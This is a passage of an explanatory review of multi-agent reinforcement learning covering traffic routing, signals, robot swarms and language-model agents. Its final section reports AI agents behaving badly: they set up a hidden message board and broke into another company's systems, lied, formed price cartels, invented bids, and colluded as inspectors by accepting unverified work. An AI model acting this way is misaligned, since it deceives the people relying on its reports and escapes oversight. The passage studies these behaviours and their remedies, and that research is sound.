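The social reward therefore reduced the harm to human drivers by about a third. The automated vehicles' extra gain of 0.05 percentage points is far smaller than the variation between runs, so it is safer to conclude that the social reward did not make them worse off on average. Raising β to 0.2 helped human drivers by another 0.1 points but left automated vehicles 1.3 points worse off. Selfish vehicles also lengthened human trips in Provins, and a β of 0.1 reduced the harm there too. The team measured trips over 100 days with learning switched off, so the results show that the vehicles had learned useful policies, but not that they had reached an equilibrium.

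In *URB*, selfish learners in Ingolstadt had trips at least 12% longer than the all-human average. The 2026 vehicles had a different algorithm, more training and more useful observations, and the two studies do not separate the effects of these differences. Whether learned routing helps or harms its users may therefore depend as much on these design choices as on the road network.

Measuring the delay each vehicle causes also takes a lot of computation. With about 414 automated vehicles and 10,000 days, it took 4.14 million extra simulations. The team tried giving the social reward only to the vehicles whose choices seemed to affect traffic most. When a tenth of the automated vehicles received it, their trips became 0.18% longer and the selfish vehicles' trips became 4.21% shorter, which would give passengers good reason to prefer a selfish vehicle.

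The advantage of having an automated vehicle may also shrink as more people get one. *RouteRL* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) found that automated vehicles in a simulation of Manhattan were faster than human drivers under every reward tested, but the gap narrowed when the automated vehicles' share rose from 12.5% to 20%.

### Training in a live city

A commuter makes one trip to work a day, so 8,000 episodes of training on real roads would take almost 22 years. Vehicles would spend much of that time trying bad routes with passengers on board. They therefore have to learn mainly in simulation, where many days pass quickly and bad routes don't delay real passengers.

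The simulations leave out much of what makes real traffic hard to predict. In these studies, each driver leaves at the same time every day for the same destination and chooses among two to four routes. Real drivers change their plans, and Psarou and colleagues note that a real network can offer as many as 10⁴⁰ feasible routes between two points. A policy that works in the simulator may need more training on the road, which would cause the delays that simulation was meant to avoid.

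Human drivers also learn. In the Csömör study, each simulated driver keeps an expected travel time for every route and moves it a fifth of the way towards the time of the latest trip. A typical driver choosing between two routes takes the one that seems two minutes faster about 73% of the time. When automated vehicles crowd onto a route, human drivers' expectations change over the following days and they switch routes, so the vehicles' own experience goes out of date.

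Human drivers' adaptation made a large difference on the two-route network. When they could switch routes with a probability of 10%, IPPO and MAPPO still converged, but traffic moved from the better equilibrium towards the worse one. Human trips averaged 74.1 seconds with IPPO and 78.0 with MAPPO, compared with 53.1 before the automated vehicles arrived. In Csömör, by contrast, the selfish vehicles' gains lasted after human drivers began learning again. *URB* and the 2026 study kept human behaviour fixed during training and testing, so their results may not hold once people adapt.

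The delay that training on real roads would cause other drivers is hard to estimate. In *URB*, trips in Ingolstadt averaged 4.21 minutes before training and 1.2 to 1.8 minutes longer during it. But the fixed rule, which involves no learning, added 0.87 minutes by the same measure, so learning accounts for only part of the delay.

### Traffic signals

In learned signal control, the agent is usually the controller at one junction. It observes how many cars are queuing in each lane, how long they have waited and which lanes have a green light. Every few seconds it decides whether to change the lights, within fixed safety rules that set minimum green times and prevent conflicting greens. Its reward is typically the negative of either the number of cars waiting at its own junction or their total waiting time.

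Such a reward can lead one junction to push its queue onto the next. Suppose junction A sends 15 cars towards junction B in each light cycle, but B can let only 10 through. A's reward improves because its queue shrinks, while the queue at B grows by five cars per cycle. If the road between them holds 20 cars, it is full after four cycles. Cars then back up into junction A and block the side streets, even when those have a green light.

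One remedy is to compare the queue in front of a light with the queue on the road beyond it. Traffic engineers call the difference *pressure*. Suppose 12 cars are waiting on the main road at A and 18 are queuing beyond it, while five cars wait on a side street that leads to an empty road. A controller that serves the longest queue gives the main road a green light. One that serves the highest pressure chooses the side street, because its pressure is 5 − 0 = 5 and the main road's is 12 − 18 = −6. Engineers can program this rule directly, so it is a useful baseline for learned controllers. Another remedy is to include neighbouring junctions' queues in each agent's observations and reward.

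Neighbouring junctions also need to coordinate their timing. If junctions A and B are 400 metres apart, a car travelling at 50 km/h takes about 29 seconds to get from A to B, so B's light should turn green about 29 seconds after A's. If A changes its timing as it learns, B's best timing changes too. Drivers may also change their routes, since shorter waits on one road attract traffic from others. A controller trained with fixed traffic flows will not have learned to expect this change in traffic.

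Two long-established adaptive signal systems, SCOOT and SCATS, adjust timings from road sensors, but they use methods that engineers designed rather than policies learned from rewards. Most evidence for learned signal control comes from simulation, where an agent can have an exact count of every queue, whereas real sensors miss cars and break down. The size of any improvement also depends on the comparison, because a fixed timetable is much easier to beat than a well-tuned adaptive system.

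Learned policies have also set speed limits on real motorways. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) and *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit Control System* (2025) describe electronic signs controlled this way. The later paper covers Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, and uses data from 276 cameras along 4.2 miles of road to assess how well the signs warned drivers in advance. These deployments are evidence that learned controllers can operate outside a simulator. But good warnings do not necessarily make trips shorter, and a speed limit cannot hold back a queue as a red light can, so the deployments provide little evidence about learned control of signals at junctions.

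### Smoothing stop-and-go waves

Dense traffic can stop and start without any accident or bottleneck, which wastes fuel. One driver slows slightly, the driver behind reacts late and brakes a little harder, and the disturbance grows as it passes back through the line. If each driver's slowdown is 5% larger than the last, a slowdown of 2 km/h grows to about 37 km/h after 60 cars.

A car can damp the wave by keeping a steady speed while the gap in front of it grows and shrinks. Suppose the car ahead alternates between 20 and 60 km/h, for 30 seconds each. A follower at a constant 40 km/h never has to brake, but its gap varies by about 167 metres, which leaves room for other drivers to cut in. A practical controller must therefore balance a steady speed against a short gap.

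The early evidence comes from closed tracks. Caltrans, California's transport department, reports that a simple hand-designed controller called the FollowerStopper smoothed traffic waves in a ring-road experiment and cut the energy use of all the cars by up to 40%. That saving did not come from learning, and a ring road lacks a motorway's entrances, exits and changing traffic. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, used deep reinforcement learning to find controllers in simulation.

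*Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a single-agent method for training a motorway controller, using recorded trajectories from real traffic on Interstate 24 and information about traffic further ahead. In simulation, the controller saved fuel even when few of the cars used it. Recorded cars do not change their behaviour as the agent learns, so training on recordings avoids non-stationarity, but recordings alone cannot show how other drivers would respond to the controller.

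The road test took place on Interstate 24 from 14 to 18 November 2022. Vanderbilt University's *Circles Consortium concluded 5-day open-track study using I-24 Motion Testbed* describes 100 Nissan Rogues fitted with AI-powered cruise control. According to *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023), the organisers trained more than 150 drivers, who drove two fixed routes in the morning rush hour. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) put the expected share of automated cars at 1–3% of traffic, or about one for every 30 to 100 human-driven vehicles.

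Some of the controllers on the road were learned and others were hand-designed. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes the learned ones, which the team developed in simulation before putting them in the cars, and discusses their smoothing benefits in simulation and on the road. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* describes a hand-designed controller and reports that a single automated car could reduce how much speeds varied along cars' paths in dense traffic.

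The test therefore supports the claim that a few controlled cars can smooth the traffic around them. It is weaker evidence about how much fuel a learned controller saves across a whole motorway. Traffic varies from morning to morning, and several controllers were in use during the same week, so it would be hard to attribute an overall improvement to any one of them. *Design, Preparation, and Execution of the 100-AV Field Test* presents the experiment partly as a guide to running large trials in live traffic.

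*Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) later reconstructed more than 500,000 vehicle trajectories from nine weeks of weekday morning data from the same road in 2024. It estimates how much pollution would be avoided if the waves were eliminated, so its results do not measure the effect of any controller.

### Owners, rewards and coordination

The three uses differ in how far the agents' interests agree and in who could make them cooperate.

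| Use | Owner | Reward | Means of coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route choice | Many private owners or rival fleets | Usually each vehicle's own travel time | Little between owners; possible within a fleet |
| Traffic signals | Usually one city or road authority | Local queues, or delay across several junctions | Shared data and central timing plans |
| Wave smoothing | One consortium in the Tennessee test; many owners in ordinary use | Smooth, economical driving with a reasonable gap | Local reactions, sometimes with data on traffic ahead |

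Traffic signals offer the best conditions for cooperation. A city can give all its signals a common goal and train them together, so if one junction pushes its queue onto the next, the city can correct this as a design fault. The main obstacles are technical, such as poor sensors and difficulty working out which junction caused a delay.

Route choice is the hardest case, because nobody controls all the vehicles and each owner gains by ignoring the delay its cars cause to others. A city could charge owners for that delay through tolls, which would give even selfish ones a reason to route their cars away from crowded roads. Central control would let a fleet coordinate, but Psarou and colleagues point out that travellers would have to share their origins and destinations. In their experiment, central control sped up learning only in some cases, and only by a few days.

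In wave smoothing, drivers' interests mostly align, since smoother flow saves fuel for the controlled car and those behind it. The cars need little coordination, which helps explain why researchers could use a controller trained as a single agent in a fleet of 100 cars. But the owner of a smoothing car puts up with other drivers cutting in, while much of the benefit goes to the cars behind. Carmakers may therefore prefer a cruise control that follows more closely, and controllers from different makers may not work well together.

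## What goes wrong in swarms of learning robots?

A robot swarm is a group of robots that coordinate without a central controller while they work. Unlike cars on a public road, the robots often have a single owner, who can train them together and give them a common goal. This removes many conflicts of interest, but the robots can still block one another, collide or follow one that has broken down.

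### One policy for many robots

Engineers usually train a swarm in simulation and give every robot a copy of the same neural network. The robots act differently because each has its own observations. In *LEARN*, Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) put one such network on six Crazyflies, palm-sized drones with four rotors. Each drone detected obstacles up to 2 metres away with a low-resolution distance sensor and received the positions and velocities of its two nearest neighbours by radio. It computed its own rotor thrusts on a processor with 192 KB of memory. The drones flew indoors and outdoors at up to 2 metres per second, and the method worked with up to 24 drones in simulation.

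The reward can be individual or shared. Sun, Xu and Malikopoulos (2026), in *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Robot Coordination under Communication Loss*, give all N robots in a simulated warehouse the same reward at each step:

R = (1/N) Σ [q₁ × progress + q₂ × arrival − q₃ × collision − q₄ × unfinished].

The sum is over the robots. "Progress" is how much closer a robot has come to its goal, the other three terms are 1 or 0, and the weights q₁ to q₄ are positive. A centralised critic uses this reward in training, but no central controller runs the fleet afterwards.

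The setting becomes mixed if each robot has its own tasks or energy budget. Suppose two delivery drones would both deliver more if they took turns hovering as a radio relay. If each drone's reward is its own deliveries minus the energy it uses, neither gains by hovering first. Fleets with different owners face a similar conflict when they share airspace, since a collision harms everyone but each owner gains when the others' drones give way.

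Robots on opposing teams cooperate with their teammates and compete with the other team. *A Comprehensive Survey on Multi-Agent Cooperative Decision-Making* (Jin, Du and colleagues, 2025) gives robot football as an example. *Decentralized End-to-End Multi-AAV Pursuit Using Predictive Spatio-Temporal Observation via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports outdoor flights in which a team of drones used learned behaviour to surround an evader without colliding. However, the pursuers located the evader using position estimates that the drones shared, and a real opponent would not share its position.

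### Which robot earned the reward?

A shared reward tells a robot how well the team did, but not how much the robot contributed. Working this out is the *credit assignment* problem. Suppose four warehouse robots deliver 10 boxes in an hour:

| Robot | Own deliveries | Team reward | Team total without it | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier | 6 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Carrier that often blocks the first one | 4 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
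| Robot that clears fallen packaging | 0 | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Idle robot | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

With the team reward, the idle robot gets 10 for standing still. If the first carrier performs well for an hour, the idle robot's value estimate for standing still rises too.

Rewarding each robot for its own deliveries discourages idleness, but *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (2023) warns that such local rewards encourage greed. In the table, these rewards would give the blocking carrier 4 and the clearing robot nothing, although the clearing robot adds more to the total.

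The *difference reward* compares the team's result with what it would have been without the robot:

Dᵢ = G(a) − G(a₋ᵢ, cᵢ),

where G is the team's reward, a is everyone's actions, a₋ᵢ is the other robots' actions and cᵢ is a fixed default for robot i, such as being absent. Robot i's own choices do not affect the second term, so any change that raises Dᵢ raises the team's reward by the same amount.

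The main benefit of the difference reward is less noise. According to *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023), agents have trouble telling their teammates' exploration from random events. Suppose 20 robots work independently, and each one's hourly deliveries have a standard deviation of 2 boxes. The team total then has a standard deviation of 2√20, or about 9, so a one-box improvement by one robot is hard to detect. The difference reward removes the other 19 robots' variation, which cuts the experience needed to detect the improvement by a factor of about 20.

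Estimating what would have happened without each robot usually takes extra simulations. The difference reward can also be misleading when robots duplicate each other's work. If two robots rush to an urgent box that either could carry, removing either one changes nothing, so both receive zero. *Speaking the Language of Teamwork* (2025) avoids the extra simulations by training individual rewards on rankings from GPT-4o, a language model. In a simulated rescue, these rewards penalised an agent for doing nothing useful while its teammate made progress. The quality of these rewards depends on how well GPT-4o judges who helped.

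### Collisions between racing drones

Drone racing is a mixed setting because every pilot loses from a crash, but only one can win. Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared ways of training drones to race. Drones trained alone all learned the same fast line, so when four of them raced in simulation, the chance of a collision at the first gate was 85%. Four drones trained together learned to take different lines and almost never collided. But when copies of one of those four policies raced each other, the drones completed only about 60% of the race on average, because the other drones no longer left room for them.

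As a remedy, the team trained drones against a "league" of past copies and 20 other policies, some of which ignored their rivals. Across simulated races of different sizes, this cut the average crash rate to 23%, from 78% for drones trained alone. Crowding was still a problem, and in races with eight drones, the average share of the race completed fell to 56%.

In real races at up to 22 metres per second, every league-trained drone finished when two or three raced together. When four raced, they completed 91% of the race on average, but that average covers only three races. In five one-on-one races against a five-time Swiss champion, the learned drone always finished, while the champion completed 53% of the course on average. The champion usually trailed and took more risks to catch up.

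A drone that learns to race can also gain by making its rival crash. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) rewarded two drones with 10 points for passing a gate in the lead, 5 for passing it behind and 50 for completing a lap first. A drone lost 2 points for its own final crash and nothing for causing the other's. In one real race, the leader used a blocking move that nobody had programmed, flying wide into a gate and forcing its rival into the frame.

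The same team found that a weak opponent can be dangerous. One policy lost to every other opponent in the real races, but drew all three races against the team's best policy because its unfamiliar flying led the better drone to crash. The better drone had a clear lead in two of those races.

### Collision-avoidance layers

A *safety filter* checks each action before the robot carries it out and replaces an unsafe one with the closest safe alternative. Many filters use a *control barrier function*. Let h be the distance between two robots minus the smallest distance allowed. The filter requires

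dh/dt + αh ≥ 0,

where α is a positive constant. If α is 2 per second, robots with 0.5 metres to spare may approach each other at up to 1 metre per second, and robots with 0.1 metres to spare at up to 0.2. The spare distance can shrink but never falls below zero. This guarantee requires accurate positions, a correct model of how the robots move and enough braking power to follow the filter's commands.

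A filter can also keep robots from learning about danger. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, trained three simulated robots with a standard algorithm and a filter, then removed the filter. Without it, the robots collided in 98% of episodes. During training, the filter had corrected every dangerous action, so the robots never experienced the consequences and had no data from near-collisions.

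A central filter must check every pair of robots. Going from three robots to twenty increased the number of pairs from 3 to 190 and the time per check from 0.3 to 16.9 milliseconds. To remove the need for the filter, Gadipudi and colleagues trained the policy on the corrected actions and had it imitate the filter in artificial near-collisions. With local sensing and no filter, the new policies had no collisions in 1,800 simulated episodes. Policies trained with three robots also avoided collisions in groups of up to eight, but with twenty robots in random layouts, 3.3% of episodes had a collision.

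The team then flew three or five Crazyflies without a filter. In 17 of 18 flights, every drone reached its goal without contact. The paper proves limits on the chance of collision for robots that can change velocity instantly, but relies on tests for robots that must accelerate, such as drones.

### Safe in pairs, unsafe in threes

A filter that works for every pair can fail for a group. Suppose robots A and C approach a stationary robot B from opposite directions in a narrow corridor at 2 metres per second. Each is 1.5 metres from B, and all three can speed up or slow down by 1 metre per second every second. If only A were there, it could brake while B moved away, and the gap would shrink by 1 metre. The same is true of C. But B cannot move away from both, and A and C each need 2 metres to stop, so a collision is unavoidable.

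*Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) uses learning to keep robots out of such traps. The policy receives a penalty when more than one other robot is close and still approaching, and a filter then handles the most urgent pair. In simulations with eight drones, twice as many as in training, this method had no near-collisions, while two other methods had them in about 9% of the recorded data.

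Three real Crazyflie drones had to pass through two shared waypoints. They finished in 12.95 seconds using a policy trained with the filter and in 25.29 seconds using one trained without it, although the filter was active in both flights. In the slower flight, the filter kept one drone away from a crowded waypoint, so the drone had to go round again. The method guarantees safety only for pairs of vehicles. In a simulation of air taxis, which cannot stop in mid-air, it reduced near-collisions but did not eliminate them.

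Limits on each robot's actions also help. If A and C could travel at only 1 metre per second, each would stop within half a metre without help from B. A speed limit can therefore ensure that a robot always has room to stop for a stationary obstacle it can see, but not that the group gets its work done.

### Deadlock and congestion

The filter that prevents collisions can also bring robots to a standstill. Suppose two robots meet head-on and each has its goal behind the other. Both policies output "forward", but the filter slows the robots more and more as they approach each other. With α at 2 per second, 0.5 metres of spare distance shrinks to less than a centimetre in two seconds. The robots practically stop and never reach their goals, even though neither has broken a safety rule.

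*The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (2022) proves that such standstills occur exactly at the edge of the safe region, where the pull towards each goal balances the push to avoid a collision. *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)* (Grover, Liu and Sycara, 2019) had earlier found that analysing deadlock becomes roughly exponentially more complex as the number of robots grows. Both papers give hand-designed algorithms that provably resolve deadlock.

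Shared weights can make deadlock worse. Two identical robots with mirror-image views may both reverse out of an aisle and then both enter it again. A little randomness fixes this, as it did for the two agents trying to meet. But if each robot has its own reward, each also gains when only the other reverses, as in the game of chicken.

A right-of-way rule, such as letting the rightmost robot go first, works if every robot follows it. *LiveNet* (2024) notes that such rules often fail when robots behave unpredictably and cooperation isn't guaranteed. *LIVEPOINT* (2025) instead makes small changes to robots' speeds, and guarantees that a suitable change exists as long as no two robots have identical velocities.

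In warehouses, small delays can add up to congestion. A common planning method ranks the robots by priority, and each robot plans a path around those ranked above it. In the simulated warehouse of *Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation* (2026), congestion under this method began to build up after about 30 planning steps. A learned policy that gave higher priority to robots in crowded areas kept traffic moving, and could clear jams that the older method had left behind. The policy only set the priorities, and a hand-written planner still worked out the paths.

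*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Müller, 2025) found that learned control beat hand-written rules in complex, congested layouts. In simpler layouts or where robots had plenty of room, the rules remained competitive and needed less computing power. Both warehouse studies used simulation, so they don't show how a learned fleet copes with worn wheels, dropped boxes or people on the floor.

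### Lost and late messages

Robots that coordinate by radio perform worse when messages fail, and the effect is greater in larger teams. *Lightweight Decentralized Neural Network-Based Strategies for Multi-Robot Patrolling* (2024) measured how long places went unvisited under three patrol strategies. When half the messages failed, the average time between visits rose by 5–9% with two robots and 22–26% with eight.

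A late message can be worse than a missing one if the robot treats it as current. If two drones approach each other at a combined 4 metres per second, a position that is a tenth of a second old is wrong by 40 centimetres. *Decoupled Delay Compensation* (2026) adds an estimator that works out the present situation from late reports, without retraining the policy.

Sun and colleagues divide the warehouse fleet into groups and predict any message that fails to arrive from another group. The grouping also cuts traffic. If 100 robots all report to one another, they send 9,900 reports per step, while five groups need at most 400. The method assumes that messages within a group always arrive. Its safety filter checks every move a neighbouring robot could make next, but it may start from a predicted position, and the check could be useless if that prediction is wrong.

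Many flight tests avoid these problems by using a central system to track the drones. In *CrazyMARL* (2025), two drones carried a load together without exchanging messages, but a motion-capture system, which tracks objects with cameras around the room, gave each drone the positions of its partner and the load. Geles, Pasumarti, Gadipudi, Choi and their colleagues also used motion capture. Chiu and colleagues' six drones did all their sensing and computing on board, so their test of a swarm without central control is stronger.

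### Faulty and hostile members

Engineers call a fault *Byzantine* if a robot may behave in any way, including sending false reports. *Swarm Oracle* (2025) explains that the cause may be a defect that makes one robot erratic or an attacker who coordinates several. Suppose ten robots estimate a distance, and nine report 20 metres while the tenth reports 1,000. The average is 118, but the median, the middle value, is still 20. A median works only while honest robots are in the majority, and even then a subtler false report could shift it slightly.

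False messages can also disrupt training. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrupted one or two communication links among ten simulated robots that were learning to fly in formation. Its algorithm, which relies on spare links in the network, earned more reward than the other methods tested.

A hostile robot can mislead its teammates without sending messages, because they also react to its movements. *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (2023) showed that a single attacker could lead a trained team into very poor joint behaviour, both in simulation and with real robots. Deception can also arise without an attacker. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes work by Blumenkamp and Prorok in which self-interested robots learned to send manipulative messages.

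Expelling suspected robots can also remove honest ones. *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (2026) tests hand-written rules that let a swarm remove members. In one simulation, new robots kept joining, and each had a 50% chance of being Byzantine. The swarm expelled many honest robots as well, partly because a rule for catching colluders flagged estimates close to the group's average, so it also flagged honest robots as they came to agree. *Swarm Oracle* instead lowers a faulty robot's reputation but lets it stay and recover.

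A collision filter can allow for a hostile robot by assuming it will make the worst possible move. Under the speed and acceleration limits in Choi and colleagues' tests, a drone at least 1 metre from another can stay at least half a metre away, whatever the other does. That holds against one hostile drone, but two could still trap a third between them.

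## What changes when the learners are language models?

A language model agent is a large language model that acts through tools or messages over many steps. The agents in most earlier sections started from random behaviour, but a language model starts with behaviour learned from human text. It can already bargain, explain what a cartel is and describe how people cheat on tests.

A language model can also learn in two ways. Reinforcement learning changes its weights, and the new behaviour then appears in every later conversation. In-context learning, described earlier, leaves the weights unchanged, but the model can still pick up a bad habit in three or four rounds. An operator can usually remove such a habit by clearing the agent's memory, while removing one from the weights takes further training.

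### Training models on their own rewards

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* studies learning through weight updates. Pairs of agents built on small open models played one of three games, and each agent learned from its own reward. The training repeats three steps:

1. The program plays the same game K times, with the same random events each time.
2. For each playthrough k, it compares the agent's return G from a given turn onwards with the average of the other playthroughs: Aₖ = Gₖ − (1/(K − 1)) Σ Gₘ, where the sum runs over the others.
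3. It adjusts the agent's weights to make the text it wrote on that turn more likely if Aₖ is positive, and less likely if it is negative.

In one of the games, Trust-and-Split, two agents divide ten coins. In each round, the agent with the winning hand in rock-paper-scissors values each coin at 10, and the other values each at 1. Each agent sees only its own hand. Each sends one message and then claims up to ten coins. If the claims add up to more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to the claims. If both agents claim everything, each gets five coins, and their average reward is (50 + 5)/2 = 27.5. If the agent that values the coins less leaves them all to the other, the average is (100 + 0)/2 = 50, and each agent has the winning hand in some rounds.

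After reinforcement learning, models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families earned the greedy payoff in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, they had earned more before training, so training removed cooperation that was already there. In Trust-and-Split, the models told the truth about their hands and then claimed every coin.

Training on the sum of both rewards raised the average to 49.9, but agents trained this way earned only 17.5 against greedy ones, which earned 50.6. Advantage Alignment, the shaping method from an earlier section, produced agents that averaged 41.6 with each other and 26.2 against greedy agents. But two of eight training runs still ended in greedy play, and all three runs with Olmo 3, a model from another family, broke down into malformed text.

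Cooperative habits can also make a model easy to exploit. The same team trained a 7-billion-parameter model against a frozen copy of the much larger GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort. The small model learned to claim that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get more coins, and the large model accepted this.

### What team, relative and competitive rewards encourage

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (August 2026), Will Anderson considered how the choice of reward might shape models that train together. Anderson works for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation between AI systems.

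Team rewards encourage agents to go along with the group. AI companies already train models as *subagents*, which carry out tasks that a coordinating model assigns. OpenAI believes this training helped cause an incident in July 2026. Its agents were meant to take a cybersecurity test separately, but they set up a hidden message board and together broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Anderson adds that limits on message length push agents to write tersely, which may make their messages harder for people to read.

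Under relative rewards, each agent's reward depends on its share of the group's success. An earlier section treated working out that share as a measurement problem, but language model agents could also influence the measurement. Anderson expects agents to free-ride, claim credit falsely, and make their work hard to follow so that others cannot copy it. No incident yet supports this prediction.

Competitive rewards encourage conflict, exploitation and attempts to gain power over rivals. Adding a grader model to penalise such behaviour may not help, because agents that still benefit from it have an incentive to hide it from the grader.

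A reward for winning can also provide too little information for a model to learn much. In social deduction games, players have secret roles and vote on whom to trust, so the result depends on what everyone said. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) found that models did not reliably learn these games from wins and losses alone. They improved when training also rewarded reading other players and influencing them. Human judges rated the resulting agents as more persuasive, which helps their teammates but not their opponents.

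### Cartels in Vending-Bench Arena

Anderson's main evidence about competitive training comes from Vending-Bench Arena, a test by the company Andon Labs in which models run rival vending machine businesses for a simulated year and try to make as much money as possible. Anderson writes that Claude lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals in the Arena after Anthropic trained it to resist hostile agents. Claude Opus 4.6 had already avoided paying refunds and coordinated prices in Andon Labs' simulations, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*.

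The explanation comes from Anthropic, which on 28 May published its *System Card* (2026) on the pre-release tests of Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anderson, Anthropic blamed the behaviours on training in business skills and training in resisting hostile agents. It left both out of Opus 4.8, and the behaviours "disappeared".

That claim is too strong for price cartels. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published the same day, found that the model still joined them, though less than earlier models did. The company found no deception or power-seeking. Opus 4.8 also made much less money than its predecessors, so leaving this training out may hurt performance.

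Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) called the next model, Claude Fable 5, a step back towards earlier models. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12, according to a summary by the news site NeuronFeed. With so few runs, a difference at least this large would occur about one time in ten even if the two models were equally likely to form cartels.

TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 set a record average balance of $11,182 in a vending machine simulation while inventing bids from suppliers. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* counts 11 price agreements that the model made and then broke by secretly charging less. The lower prices benefited the simulated customers, but a business partner would find the broken agreements alarming.

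This history makes Anthropic's explanation plausible, but it is not a controlled experiment, because successive models differ in many other ways. A better test would train the same model twice, with and without the suspect material.

### Accurate feedback that rewards skipping the check

As noted in the first section, an inspector and the agent it inspects might cooperate at the expense of whoever relies on the inspection. Shi, Zhang and Yang built a game in which the two do this without being asked to. In *PROVE*, Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) explain why this happens and test a remedy.

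Two agents work together for ten episodes. In each one, both complete a task, such as finding a bug, and then judge each other's work. The rule is to accept the work only after receiving the complete log of how the other agent did it. But logs usually run between 3,000 and 17,000 characters, and each agent can send only about 1,000, so an agent that follows the rule has to reject the work. After each episode, the agents learn whether their verdicts matched the truth, and each correct verdict earns 10 points.

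If the other agent's work is correct with probability p, an agent that accepts it without checking earns an average reward of 10p, and one that rejects it without checking earns 10(1 − p). The agents are right about 87% of the time, so accepting earns 8.7 and rejecting earns 1.3. The feedback is accurate, but it depends only on whether the verdict is correct, not on whether the agent had any evidence for it. The incentive to skip the check also grows as the agents get better at their work.

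A penalty for accepting faulty work is hard to set. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1, with an extra loss of λ for accepting faulty work. Accepting unseen still pays whenever

λ < (4p − 2)/(1 − p).

The limit is about 11 when p is 0.87, and 36 when p is 0.95.

Agents respond to this feedback in context, by writing private notes after each episode. In the original study's records, 98 of 100 Qwen3.6 agents wrote a note relaxing the rule before they first accepted work without the log. In Luo and colleagues' own runs of this model, both agents accepted work without the log in 65.0% of episodes, although neither did so in the first episode.

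The agents do not need to make a deal to collude. When Luo and colleagues paired an ordinary agent with one they had trained to reject, the ordinary agent still accepted without the log 69.0% of the time, close to the 72.5% with an ordinary partner. So it was mainly responding to its own feedback, not returning a favour. For the person relying on the checks, the result still amounts to collusion.

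### Collusion that outlasts its incentive

If the reward causes the habit, removing the reward might end it. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, tested this in October with a shorter version of the game. Cahyono saved each pair's history once both agents had accepted unverified work twice, then restarted from that history under different conditions. The test used 15 histories for each of three models. The table gives the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted unverified work.

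| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reward continues) | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, and the agents know | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward continues, with a penalty and an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, past chat deleted | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Reward stops, all memory deleted | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The weights never changed, so the habit must have persisted through the agents' record of past episodes. Deleting part of that record often didn't remove the habit, because an agent's earlier verdicts, the reasons for them and the chat could each preserve it.

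Replacing one agent also had limited effect. With the reward off, the newcomer never accepted unverified work, but the remaining agent still did so in 56% to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model. With the reward on, collusion came back. For Gemini, it returned within five episodes in 13 of 15 runs, compared with 4 of 15 when both agents were new. Q-learners in the pricing experiments adapted to one particular partner, whereas these agents had come to treat a summary as sufficient evidence, which they could do with any partner.

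The most reliable fix was making the rule possible to follow. Once complete logs could get through, agents that had been colluding accepted deliberately faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. Cahyono studied only pairs that had started colluding within ten episodes, so the percentages probably overstate how persistent collusion is among agents in general.

### PROVE

Luo and colleagues' method, PROVE, changes the weights instead of the game. The agents keep their memory and see the same misleading feedback, but training uses a different reward for each verdict:

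| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log received | +1 if the work is correct, −1 if not | +1 if the work is faulty, −1 if not |
| No complete log | −1 | 0 |

Rejecting when the log is missing is now better no matter how reliable the partner is, and checking the log is better still when it is available. A simple text comparison determines whether the log arrived, so agents cannot succeed by persuading a judge.

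The program also rewards each step according to the result it most affects. For example, a private note gets the reward for the agent's next verdict. The agent's own task has a separate reward because the agent uses the same weights for both jobs. After four rounds of training, task success was 86.7% with that separate reward and 80.8% without it.

After 192 training interactions of six episodes each, collusion fell from 65.0% to 1.0% of episodes, while task success hardly changed (87.0% before and 86.5% after). The agents were still told that their rejections were wrong, but they relaxed the rule in their notes less often and rarely acted on those notes when they did. Before training, 72% of such notes led to an unverified acceptance in the next episode, compared with 9% afterwards. The effect of the training also persisted with a reworded rule, different message limits and an untrained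 partner.

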